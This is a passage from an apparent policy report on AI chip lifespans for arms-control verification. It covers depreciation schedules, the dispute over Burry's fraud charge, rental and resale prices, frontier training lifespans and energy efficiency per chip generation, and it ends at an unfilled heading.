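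| Company | Useful life | Recent changes and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | From 5 to 6 in January 2024; back to 5 for some equipment in January 2025, because of the faster pace of AI development |
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 4 to 6 in January 2023, after a reassessment |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 in July 2022, because of better software for running the equipment and advances in technology |
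| Meta | 5.5 years | From 5 to 5.5 in January 2025, after a reassessment |
| Oracle | 6 years | From 4 to 5 in 2023, then to 6 in fiscal 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 6 since 2023 |
| Nebius | 4 years | |

Nebius, like CoreWeave, is a specialist AI cloud company. The other five are much larger and more varied businesses.

Amazon shortened the accounting life of servers in the same month that Meta lengthened it. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, presented the longer life as an efficiency gain, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Amazon cited progress in technology as a reason for a shorter life, while Microsoft cited it as a reason for a longer one. Either can be right, because better software can keep an old server useful and better chips can make it not worth keeping.

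Small changes to a depreciation schedule can change reported profit by billions of dollars. Adding half a year to the useful life of its servers cut Meta's depreciation by $2.92 billion in 2025 and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Amazon's change had the opposite effect, adding $889 million to its depreciation in the first nine months of 2025, according to a company filing quoted in Usvyatsky (2025), *Depreciation of GPUs*.

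These figures cover servers and networking equipment as a class, not AI chips alone. Usvyatsky points out that when Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their schedules between 2022 and 2024, many of their data centres held mostly CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. The companies set a life for the whole fleet, probably without making any judgement about GPUs, and then added large numbers of GPUs to it. Microsoft's range of two to six years is too wide to show how it treats any particular chip.

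### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, drew wide attention to the issue in November 2025. He accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by stretching useful lives, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". In Usvyatsky's summary, Burry puts the real economic life of Nvidia-based equipment at two or three years because Nvidia releases new chips so quickly. Burry estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

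Nvidia disputed Burry's claims in a memo to Wall Street analysts, and Burry stood by them (Bloomberg, *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back*, 2025). Nvidia and CoreWeave both defend depreciation schedules of four to six years. CoreWeave points out that its customers sign five-year contracts (Duprey, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for the chips under such contracts, provided the customers can pay.

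Others argue that old chips stay useful for longer than Burry allows. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, cites an analysis by the research firm Alpine Macro, which says software updates have made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. The firm adds that answering users' queries, unlike training, often does not require the latest hardware. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about software in November 2026.

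Burry replies that a chip can be in full use without being worth much. In a post quoted by Webull, he rejects the idea that a longer depreciation schedule is justified because chips more than three or four years old are fully booked. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar makes a related objection to Nvidia's claim that used chips have plenty of buyers. These buyers are a much smaller market than Nvidia's own customers, and they would have to absorb each generation before the next one arrives 12 to 18 months later. They also need power, cooling and expertise, so many potential buyers are the same companies that want to sell. Kshirsagar expects old chips to sell, but at prices too low to support a useful life of five or six years.

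The accusation of fraud has the least support. Usvyatsky explains that under US accounting rules a useful life is an estimate, which companies are expected to revise as evidence comes in. To show that an estimate was an error, a critic would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or that the company had broken the accounting rules. Usvyatsky makes the milder complaint that companies did not revisit their schedules when they switched to GPUs. She expected companies with six-year schedules to shorten them to five, as Amazon had. Microsoft had not done so by June 2026, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

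By late 2026, the evidence on how long chips stay useful had moved against Burry. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, relies mainly on the prices customers were still paying to rent older chips. Criticism of straight-line depreciation holds up better. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, argues that this method ignores the fact that a GPU earns most of its money early. Suppose a $30,000 chip earns $15,000 in its first year, then $10,000, $7,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. Six years is the right useful life for this chip, and its total profit is $12,000. But with a flat charge of $5,000 a year, the owner reports a profit of $17,000 over the first three years and a loss of $5,000 over the last three. A company that is buying chips rapidly would therefore look more profitable than it is, even if it estimated their useful life correctly.

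Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, thinks both sides confuse separate questions. Old chips can keep working even if the accounting is wrong or the investment does not pay off, and a company may replace its chips quickly while the old ones still have value.

The dispute matters less to an arms-control inspector than to a shareholder. Burry's complaint is about chips that are still running and still listed as assets in company accounts. Even if he were right about the full $176 billion, the chips would still be in the same data centres and able to do the same work.

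### How companies arrive at the number

US accounting guidance calls depreciation "a process of allocation, not of valuation". An asset's useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to benefit from it, which may be shorter than the time it would physically last. Alphabet says in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* that it reviews useful lives for technological obsolescence and for its own planned use. The estimate cannot extend past the date the asset is expected to break down, but for chips that fail at around 1% a year, that date is far off.

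A chip's reported life can depend more on the owner's replacement plans than on the chip itself. Cooper (2026) notes in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that two companies with the same equipment can properly report different lives if one intends to replace it sooner. That company should also expect a higher residual value. If it plans to sell the $30,000 chip for $15,000 after three years, it would report a three-year life, even though it fully expects someone else to keep using the chip. It would depreciate only $15,000 over those years, or $5,000 a year, the same annual charge as on the six-year schedule.

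Under international standards, a company must depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, as airlines do with an aircraft's frame and engines. US rules do not require this, so a company can use a single figure for parts that age at very different speeds. Cooper thinks this is a bigger problem than dishonest estimates, and that it may make early depreciation on AI equipment too low. Leases can also shorten the schedule. Microsoft writes off equipment over its useful life or the term of the lease, whichever is shorter.

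Nor does book value follow market value down. Rajgopal explains that under US rules a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, with no discount for having to wait, is less than the book value. Suppose a chip has a book value of $20,000, its owner expects it to bring in $21,000 over the rest of its life, and used ones sell for $8,000. The book value stays at $20,000. (Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so a weak chip can also hide among strong ones.)

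Companies depreciate chips on a different schedule for tax than in the accounts investors see. The United States normally lets companies deduct the cost of computers over about five years, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. Meta (2025) expected the law to reduce its US federal tax payments significantly, though part of that saving comes from easier deductions for research spending. Faster deductions make new chips cheaper to buy and may encourage companies to replace old ones sooner.

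A chip can have no remaining taxable value before it is a year old. A write-off does not make a chip irrelevant, since much of the newest AI hardware in the United States has already been written off for tax purposes.

### Why a written-off chip can still matter

A negotiator who exempted old chips because of these schedules would be assuming that a chip with no book value can no longer do anything dangerous. The 10,000 hidden H100s from the earlier examples cost $300 million at $30,000 each, and their book value falls to zero after six years on a straight-line schedule. But if 1% of them fail each year, their 15-day training run would take only about a day longer at the end of those six years.

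Commercial owners retire working chips because they can use the space, power and staff more profitably. Suppose an old chip earns $3,000 a year after running costs, while a new one in the same slot would earn $12,000 after running costs and a year's share of its purchase price. The old chip is still profitable, but the company replaces it because the new one would earn $9,000 a year more.

If controls on new production work, someone hiding chips from an agreement cannot buy better chips to replace the old ones. They therefore have good reason to keep each old chip until it fails.

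A government also need not care whether a chip is profitable. The 15-day run on 10,000 H100s takes 3.6 million chip-hours, worth about $7.6 million at the $2.10 an hour that Kshirsagar gives for renting an H100 in December 2025. If the price fell to 50 cents an hour, the same computing would be worth $1.8 million, and the resulting model would be just as capable. Falling prices hurt a cloud company's investors, but they do not hinder a weapons programme or a secret AI project.

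China's black market shows that buyers with restricted access to new chips value old ones more highly. Alpine Macro cites Chinese demand as one reason older chips keep their value, since China's own supply is well behind in quality and quantity. An agreement that monitored new chips and exempted old ones could create the same kind of demand elsewhere, because old chips would be the only ones anyone could use unobserved.

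Low prices would then make the problem worse, because many more buyers could afford a large stock. At a tenth of their original price, 10,000 H100s would cost $30 million instead of $300 million. Economic obsolescence reduces the danger only if owners destroy the chips they no longer want. If they sell them, the total stock stays the same and some of it moves to people who are harder to identify.

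The schedules are better evidence about the companies that publish them. A profit-seeking cloud company will probably stop using its H100s at some point, whatever their condition. An inspector could reasonably expect to find few of them in its main data centres ten years after purchase, but would still need to know where the rest went.

### When old chips may change hands

The end date of a depreciation schedule is its most useful detail for tracing chips. Nvidia sold very large numbers of H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. A server bought that autumn reaches zero book value in autumn 2029 on Amazon's shorter schedule, in spring 2030 on Meta's, and in autumn 2030 on Alphabet's six-year schedule. A large number of H100s could therefore come up for resale within a short period from about 2029, and each sale would create another chance to lose track of them.

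These dates are only a rough guide. A company can keep using equipment after fully writing it off, and Zeoli notes that the big cloud companies have kept some GPU models in service for seven to nine years after launch. Companies can also retire equipment early. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million in late 2024 for servers and networking equipment it had decided to retire ahead of schedule. A charge like this shows that hardware is leaving service, but not which models are involved or whether the company will scrap, sell or store them.

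Loan terms can temporarily restrict an owner from selling its chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other AI cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. CoreWeave's lenders also negotiated a six-year straight-line schedule with no residual value. While such a loan is outstanding, the lender has its own reasons to know where the hardware is. That check ends when the borrower repays the loan, which is about when the owner may want to sell the chips.

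Inspectors would learn far more from a list of chips by model and age than from a single useful life for all servers. Companies do not publish such lists, so Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data. He picked Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. He wants companies to publish a fleet table for investors to audit, which would also give inspectors a starting point for following chips after their first owner disposes of them. The table would cover only companies that report to investors. Smugglers and secret government projects, whose chips are the hardest to trace, publish no accounts.

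## Rental prices, retirement dates and training records

Owners of old AI chips have mostly kept them running. Rents for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, rose during 2026, and at least one cloud company signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029. Developers of the largest models switch to newer chips sooner, usually about four years after a chip's release, but for reasons that do not apply to most other work.

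### Rents for the A100, H100 and H200

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour from cloud companies. The H100 has one of the longest public price records, which comes from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The table shows the hourly rental prices it reports per H100.

| Period | One-year contract (middle half of prices) | Composite index |
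|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. The composite index, which also covers short-term rentals, hardly moved in those five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* suggests that this is because companies that rent out chips on demand rarely change their prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise the price, so the posted price can stay steady during a shortage. By February 2026, H100s were sold out on demand. When SemiAnalysis looked for a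 small cluster of 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing available.

Other sources also report rising rents in 2026. Carmen Li, the head of the price-data firm Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents had fallen for all chips in 2025. She said that on-demand rents at specialist AI clouds had since risen 15% to 20% for the A100, H100 and B200, starting in January 2026. Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%* reports that Amazon raised the price of reserved H200 capacity by about 15% in January.

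The A100 is the oldest of the three chips, which makes its figures the most striking. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* tracks on-demand supply at a group of cloud companies. Between March and September 2026, the share of their listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even as the number listed grew by 13%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100s than in March, and paying 20% more for each. The chips added to the listings can't have been new, because Nvidia had stopped making A100s. They had probably come off longer contracts or out of the companies' own use.

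Rents have fallen for some old chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. For models from 2020 to 2023, including the A100, H100 and H200, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the older "legacy" group, it fell 40%, from $1.77 to $1.06. The chips and providers behind each median change from month to month, which could explain some of this. If the drop is real, obsolescence does lower what people will pay, though by late 2026 it had lowered rents for chips from before 2020 but not yet for the A100.

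All these price levels are uncertain, more so than the direction of change. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cheapest H100 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September cost 16 cents an hour, but nobody could rent thousands at that price.

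### Who publishes the prices

Most of the people who publish rental prices also have something to sell. SemiAnalysis sells detailed price data and sometimes brokers rentals, and in spring 2026 it was predicting further price rises. Li's other company, Compute Exchange, sells refurbished GPUs. Ornn sells price indexes, and wrote its paper to argue against the view that each new generation makes the last one obsolete. Still, these firms have less at stake than the companies that own the chips, and their customers would notice if an index differed much from the prices they were paying.

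A more neutral source became available on 1 December 2026, when Platts, the part of S&P Global that publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began daily assessments of rents for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). These assessments do not cover the A100, and they will take time to build up a history.

Chip sellers, cloud companies and their investors make the boldest claims. On an earnings call in August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that "pricing for prior generation SKUs is at or above where it was years ago" (a SKU is a product model). SemiAnalysis' figures partly support this. The midpoint for a one-year H100 contract in April 2026 was $2.40, slightly above its level two years earlier but about a fifth below its level in early 2023.

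An earlier CoreWeave claim fits the market data less well. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports Intrator's statement in late 2025 that CoreWeave had immediately found a customer for a batch of H100s from an expired contract, at 95% of the original price. One-year H100 contracts then cost only about 56% of their early-2023 price and 73% of their mid-2024 price, so the 95% figure, though it may well be accurate, was not typical.

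Venture capital firms that have invested in AI also tend to stress how well old chips are doing. For instance, a16z's *Charts of the Week* included an item headed "GPUs, Still Not Obsolete" (Sternstein, 2026).

### The resale market

Much less is known about what used chips sell for. Companies such as Compute Exchange offer certified refurbished GPUs, but most large owners have had little reason to sell. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis complained that lenders lacked the tools to price GPU loans and that few good indexes existed even for rental prices.

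Kshirsagar, who doubted that used chips would find many buyers, proposed using rents as a test. For most customers, renting an old chip does the same job as buying one second-hand, so strong demand for used chips should show up as high rents. Rents in December 2025 suggested that demand was weak. Princeton CITP puts them at $2.10 for an H100, down about 70% from its peak, and $1.35 for an A100. Kshirsagar concluded that both rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin, which left owners with almost nothing for the hardware itself. Kshirsagar also expected that once Blackwell chips became plentiful, H100s in data centres short of power would not be worth running at any rent.

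Since then H100 rents have moved the other way, rising even though Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips in large numbers. If the December rents did cover running costs, most of the rise since has been profit for owners, who will not sell a chip cheaply while they can make that profit.

Kshirsagar's point about the depth of the second-hand market has not really been tested, though, because the large clouds have so far kept their H100s. Nobody knows how many chips that market could absorb, or at what price. The essay compares used chips to used Teslas, whose value fell 25% to 30% a year after the company cut the price of new cars, because few people buy used when new costs about the same. Used H100 prices could fall in a similar way if several large clouds sold theirs at once.

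High rents encourage first owners to keep their chips, which makes the chips easier to trace. High rents also make hoarding expensive. At $2.35 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in about $20,600 before costs, so the owner of 10,000 idle H100s gives up around $206 million in annual revenue. Few companies would accept that loss, though a government might.

Scarcity also makes it harder to know who is using a chip. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who sublet parts of the clusters they had rented. The cloud company still knows where the chips are, but the customer in its records may not be the one running the computation. An agreement that tracked only ownership would not detect this subletting.

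### Chips still in service

CoreWeave's contract for A100s runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. That is longer than any accounting life in the companies' reports, and the contract is better evidence than a forecast because the customer has committed to paying. But it doesn't show that any chip will have run for nine years. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, so the chips in the contract could be anywhere from five to nine years old when it ends. A single contract is also weak evidence of how many A100s will still be in use by then.

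Other large owners have described similar experiences:

- **Amazon.** The head of its cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke, who reports this, notes that Amazon might be swapping in unused spares as chips fail. If the statement is true, the servers that Amazon retired ahead of schedule in late 2024 did not include A100s.
- **Google.** Amin Vahdat, who runs its AI infrastructure, said in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were at 100% utilization. Users would rather have the latest generation, Vahdat added, but "they'll take whatever they can get".
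- **Nvidia.** Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still in full use.

All three companies want old chips to look valuable, and "full use" is a loose term. It can mean that every working chip has a customer, even if some of those chips sit idle part of the time, and it leaves out chips that have already failed. But the companies' statements that they still run chips of this age are consistent with each other, with the failure records and with the rents customers pay.

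### When clouds and software drop a chip

The big clouds do eventually retire chips, and Zeoli lists the most recent cases. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its release. Google Cloud closed its last P100 service on 21 September 2026, ten years after Nvidia released the chip in 2016 (Zeoli counts nine). Both clouds had already dropped the older K80 after about seven years. Zeoli says the chips still worked in all of these cases.

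A chip can stay in use elsewhere after one cloud retires it. A year after Azure dropped the V100, GPUTable still listed V100s from about five cents an hour. The date a cloud service ends is public, but the company does not have to disclose how many chips were involved or who has them now. A retirement notice therefore gives an inspector good reason to ask where the chips are going.

Software support ends at a similar age. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA. Version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the V100's generation, Volta, eight years after Volta launched. V100 owners can stay on an earlier version, and their existing programs will keep working. Over time, though, new AI software will require newer versions of CUDA, and these owners will have to adapt it themselves or do without it.

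If Nvidia keeps supporting its chips for eight years, support for the A100 will end around 2028 and for the H100 around 2030. CoreWeave's contract would then outlast Nvidia's support for the chips it covers. Losing support is a nuisance for somebody with a hidden stock, but a few good engineers can work around it, particularly if they want to run only one kind of job and can leave the software alone once it works.

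### Frontier lifespan

Developers of the largest AI models move to new chips much sooner. Epoch AI defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

To measure this, Epoch AI matched its database of notable AI models with its database of AI hardware and found the last frontier model trained on each chip design. It left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still be using it. It chose seven months because, for the V100 and later chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or shorter.

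| Group of chip designs | Number of designs | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer, frontier models | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100, frontier models | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| V100 and newer, all notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.5 years |

The figure of about four years therefore rests on five chip designs. Epoch AI prefers these to the older ones because the V100 marked the start of training on an industrial scale. Developers have trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each design since then, compared with 2.1 on each earlier design.

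Models often come out weeks or months after training ends, which makes the estimated lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use may make them too short, because the longest-lasting chips enter the sample last. Epoch AI also could not identify the hardware for 24 of 88 frontier models, though it worked out that only nine of these could change the result. (Elsewhere in the same notes, it puts the number of frontier models at 149 without explaining the difference.) These problems are unlikely to halve or double the four-year estimate.

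On this pattern, the H100 would reach the end of its frontier lifespan in 2026 and the H200, which came out in 2024, in about 2028. Both may reach it sooner. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects frontier lifespans to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three. In December 2025, the switch from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell had barely begun. Of the 20 most powerful publicly known GPU clusters, 18 still relied mainly on Hopper, and no published model was known to have been trained on Blackwell.

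Frontier lifespan measures a chip's relative relevance, not the age at which it stops being dangerous. A model makes the top ten only if it uses more computation than nearly all its rivals, and the rivals' computing budgets grow every year. In 100 days, the 10,000 hidden H100s from the earlier examples would perform about 6.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly seven times the limit in those examples, regardless of where the resulting model ranked.

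The last row of the table is more relevant to absolute capability. A model in Epoch AI's database of notable models was published six and a half years after the release of the chip it was trained on, a design at least as new as the V100. The median in that row is low because it includes several designs that few developers ever used.

### Why frontier training moves on first

A chip can leave frontier training after four years and stay in service for another four or more because its later work has different requirements.

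Developers of a frontier model want as much computing power as they can get from each chip, each connection between chips and each megawatt. The tens of thousands of chips in a training run wait for each other at every step, so adding old chips to a cluster of new ones can slow the whole job. A cluster of only old chips needs more chips, cables and restarts to do the same work. Frontier runs also keep growing, so after a few years an existing cluster is too small for a record-sized run, even if every chip in it is in perfect condition.

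Inference, running a finished model to answer users' requests, divides into much smaller pieces than training. One server or a few can often hold a whole model, and thousands of such groups can work without waiting for each other. Vahdat describes the effect on Google's data centres. The company installs its newest chips at a few sites and later moves its large-scale training to still newer chips elsewhere. The old sites then run other jobs and need much less network capacity than they did for training.

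Inference also depends less on raw arithmetic. To generate each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that memory often limits how fast the chip can work. According to IFP, an H200 gives about as much memory speed per dollar as the much newer B300. Many jobs, such as testing a model overnight, also don't need immediate answers, and Ornn argues that customers will run these on whatever hardware is cheapest.

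Ornn includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, among the jobs that tolerate older hardware. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference and can run on separate chips. A chip that is no longer good enough for the main training run may therefore still help make a frontier model more capable. Epoch AI's measure might not capture this use, because it is based on the chip that trained the model. An agreement based on the assumption that chips past their frontier lifespan are suitable only for harmless work would leave a large gap.

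### Hopper against Blackwell

How much a developer gives up by using older chips depends partly on how many bits the calculations use. In December 2025, IFP compared the H200 with the B300, the best Blackwell chip. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H200 gave 70% of the B300's training performance per dollar. IFP feared that companies in China would buy H200s in bulk. Those companies could therefore match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more.

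Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second but makes rounding errors larger. On the B300, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit. If developers can train models with 4-bit arithmetic, the H200 drops to about 20% of the B300's performance per dollar, and matching a B300 cluster with H200s costs about five times as much. When IFP wrote, no leading company was known to be training large models this way, though IFP expected some to try in 2026.

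These figures use late-2025 purchase prices, and the market has since changed. SemiAnalysis' composite indexes for spring 2026 put the B200 at $3.68 an hour and the H100 at about $2.80. Since a B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a dollar spent renting H100s bought 53% as much rated 8-bit computing power as a dollar spent renting B200s. The H100 would have had to rent for $1.47 an hour to match the B200. Customers paid nearly twice that, mainly because they couldn't get enough Blackwell chips. However, SemiAnalysis says H100s can still offer the best value for some training jobs, so rated speed is an imperfect guide to performance on real work.

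For inference, Ornn calculated the cost in September 2026 of producing a million tokens (pieces of words) on rented chips running at full capacity. It used one "dense" model, which applies all its parameters to every token, and one "sparse" model, which applies only a small part of them.

| Chip | Llama 2 70B (dense) | gpt-oss-120b (sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
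| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

On the dense model, the B200 was clearly the cheapest, and the H200 gave half as much output per dollar. On the sparse model, the A100 gave more output per dollar than every other chip, including chips two generations newer. This is plausible because sparse models need little arithmetic per token and A100s are cheap to rent. But the result is uncertain, because the A100 and H100 figures come from outside tests with different software setups, and the A100's dense figure is an estimate. Even so, the six-year-old A100 was at least competitive for a widely used type of model.

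With Rubin now shipping, the H200 will fall further behind the best chip on sale. This matters to a developer deciding how to spend a budget, but not to somebody who already has H200s and cannot buy anything newer.

### What a glut would change

Rents rose in 2026 because chips were scarce. SemiAnalysis traces the shortage to a surge in demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open models that anyone can download and run. Supply was slow to respond. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed new clusters. Meanwhile, AI developers renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases through 2028, which kept those chips off the market. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer.

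A shortage of this kind can end quickly. H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, and then for more than $8 as start-ups rushed to train their own models. The price fell to around $2 when supply caught up. In late 2025 most people in the industry expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down again, but it did not, so predictions in either direction deserve some caution.

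By the end of 2026 the market showed signs of loosening. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI companies were paying more for chips while the price of the tokens they sell was plunging. Customers were using far more AI, but growth in their spending had slowed sharply. Brokers told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use and were quietly trying to rent out the excess. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by nearly 30% and that Anthropic was handing back chips.

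Ornn's long-term prices give an idea of how far rents might fall. In August 2026 Ornn put the average rent over a three-year H100 contract at 68% of the one-month rent, and over a five-year contract at 60%. Together these imply that rent in the fourth and fifth years would average about 47% of the one-month level. The same calculation gives 74% for the A100, which has already lost much of its value, and 31% for the B200. These prices are analysts' estimates that nobody is obliged to trade at, and they were made before most of the signs of weakness appeared.

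Many H100s would still be worth running if rents fell to half of today's level, but they might not be if a deeper glut pushed rents lower, particularly where electricity is expensive. Cloud companies would then have a reason to sell their H100s before the chips are fully depreciated, so the wave of resales expected in about 2029 under current depreciation schedules could begin a year or two earlier. Negotiators who plan to register existing chips while most are still with their first owners may have less time than those schedules imply.

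## Measurements of energy use

An old chip's electricity bill partly determines how far rents must fall before the chip stops being worth running. Old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work, and the gap is widening. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so the gap matters mainly to owners who cannot get enough power. It also matters to inspectors, because a site that draws more power gives off more heat and is easier to find.

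### Performance per watt by generation

Performance per watt is a chip's speed divided by the power it draws. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip rated at one teraFLOP per second per watt does a trillion operations for each joule of energy.

A fair comparison uses the same number format, meaning the same number of bits for each number. Nvidia's advertised speeds for the H100 assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Programmers have mostly ignored this feature, according to *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), so the table uses the speeds without it, which are half as high.

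| Chip | Released | Maximum power | 16-bit teraFLOP per second | Per watt, 16-bit | Per watt, 8-bit | Per watt, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 W | 125 | 0.42 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 312 | 0.78 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 989 | 1.41 | 2.83 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 W | 2,500 | 1.79 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 4,000 | 1.74 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

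Most of these speeds come from Nvidia. The B200's speed is one eighth of what Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) gives for an eight-chip server. The B300's speed comes from Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who compiles chip data. A dash means the chip does not support floating-point arithmetic in that format. The A100 can process 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, but developers use that format mainly for inference.

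Performance per watt at 16-bit precision more than tripled between the V100 and the H100, but it has not improved since the B200. Rubin does 16-bit work 1.8 times as fast as the B200 but draws 2.3 times the power. Users can choose a more efficient 1,800-watt setting, but even if the chip lost no speed there, it would only match the B200's performance per watt.

The recent gains in performance per watt are in the shorter number formats. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's main arithmetic units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. At 16 bits, Rubin does 2.2 times as much work per watt as an A100. The ratio rises to about 10 if the job can use 8-bit numbers on Rubin, and to nearly 20 if it can use 4-bit numbers.

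In practice, developers don't get the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed over 16-bit. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.63 joules per token in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.46 joules in 8-bit, including cooling. That is a 32% reduction, compared with the 50% expected from the doubling in rated speed. The chips reached 54% of their rated speed at 16 bits and 39.5% at 8 bits.

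A working cluster is also far less energy-efficient than its chips' ratings suggest. Patel and Nishball put the energy used to train Llama 3 405B in 16-bit arithmetic at 8.8 joules per token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 trillion operations per token for this model. The cluster therefore performs 0.28 trillion operations per joule, about a fifth of the H100's rated 1.41 trillion. The gap arises because other equipment and cooling also use energy, and because the chips spend time below full speed.

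Software can make an existing chip more efficient. During 2024, new versions of Nvidia's software raised the H100s' 16-bit training speed in the GPT-3 test by 57%. If the chips drew the same power throughout, each token took over a third less electricity by the end of the year. Such gains probably run out as a chip gets older. In a test with a smaller model, speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

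### The long-run trend

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database covers more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the performance per watt of the best chips doubles about every two years. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a slower rate for machine-learning GPUs, 26% a year, which is a doubling every three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites Epoch AI for a much faster rate, 60% a year.

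Part of the disagreement is probably about whether to hold the number format constant. From the V100 to Rubin, performance per watt at 16 bits grew by about 17% a year. Comparing the V100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 8 bits gives 38% a year, and with Rubin at 4 bits 49%. Epoch AI also found that 16-bit speed per chip has grown by 36% a year, and chips have drawn more power as they got faster, so 16-bit efficiency must have grown more slowly. The 40% trend seems likely to continue, but mainly for developers who keep moving to formats with fewer bits.

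If the energy efficiency of new chips improves by 40% a year, a five-year-old chip needs about five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, and a ten-year-old chip nearly 30 times as much. The old chip becomes less relevant only relative to newer ones, since it uses no more electricity than it did when it was new and may use less with better software.

### The electricity bill for 10,000 A100s

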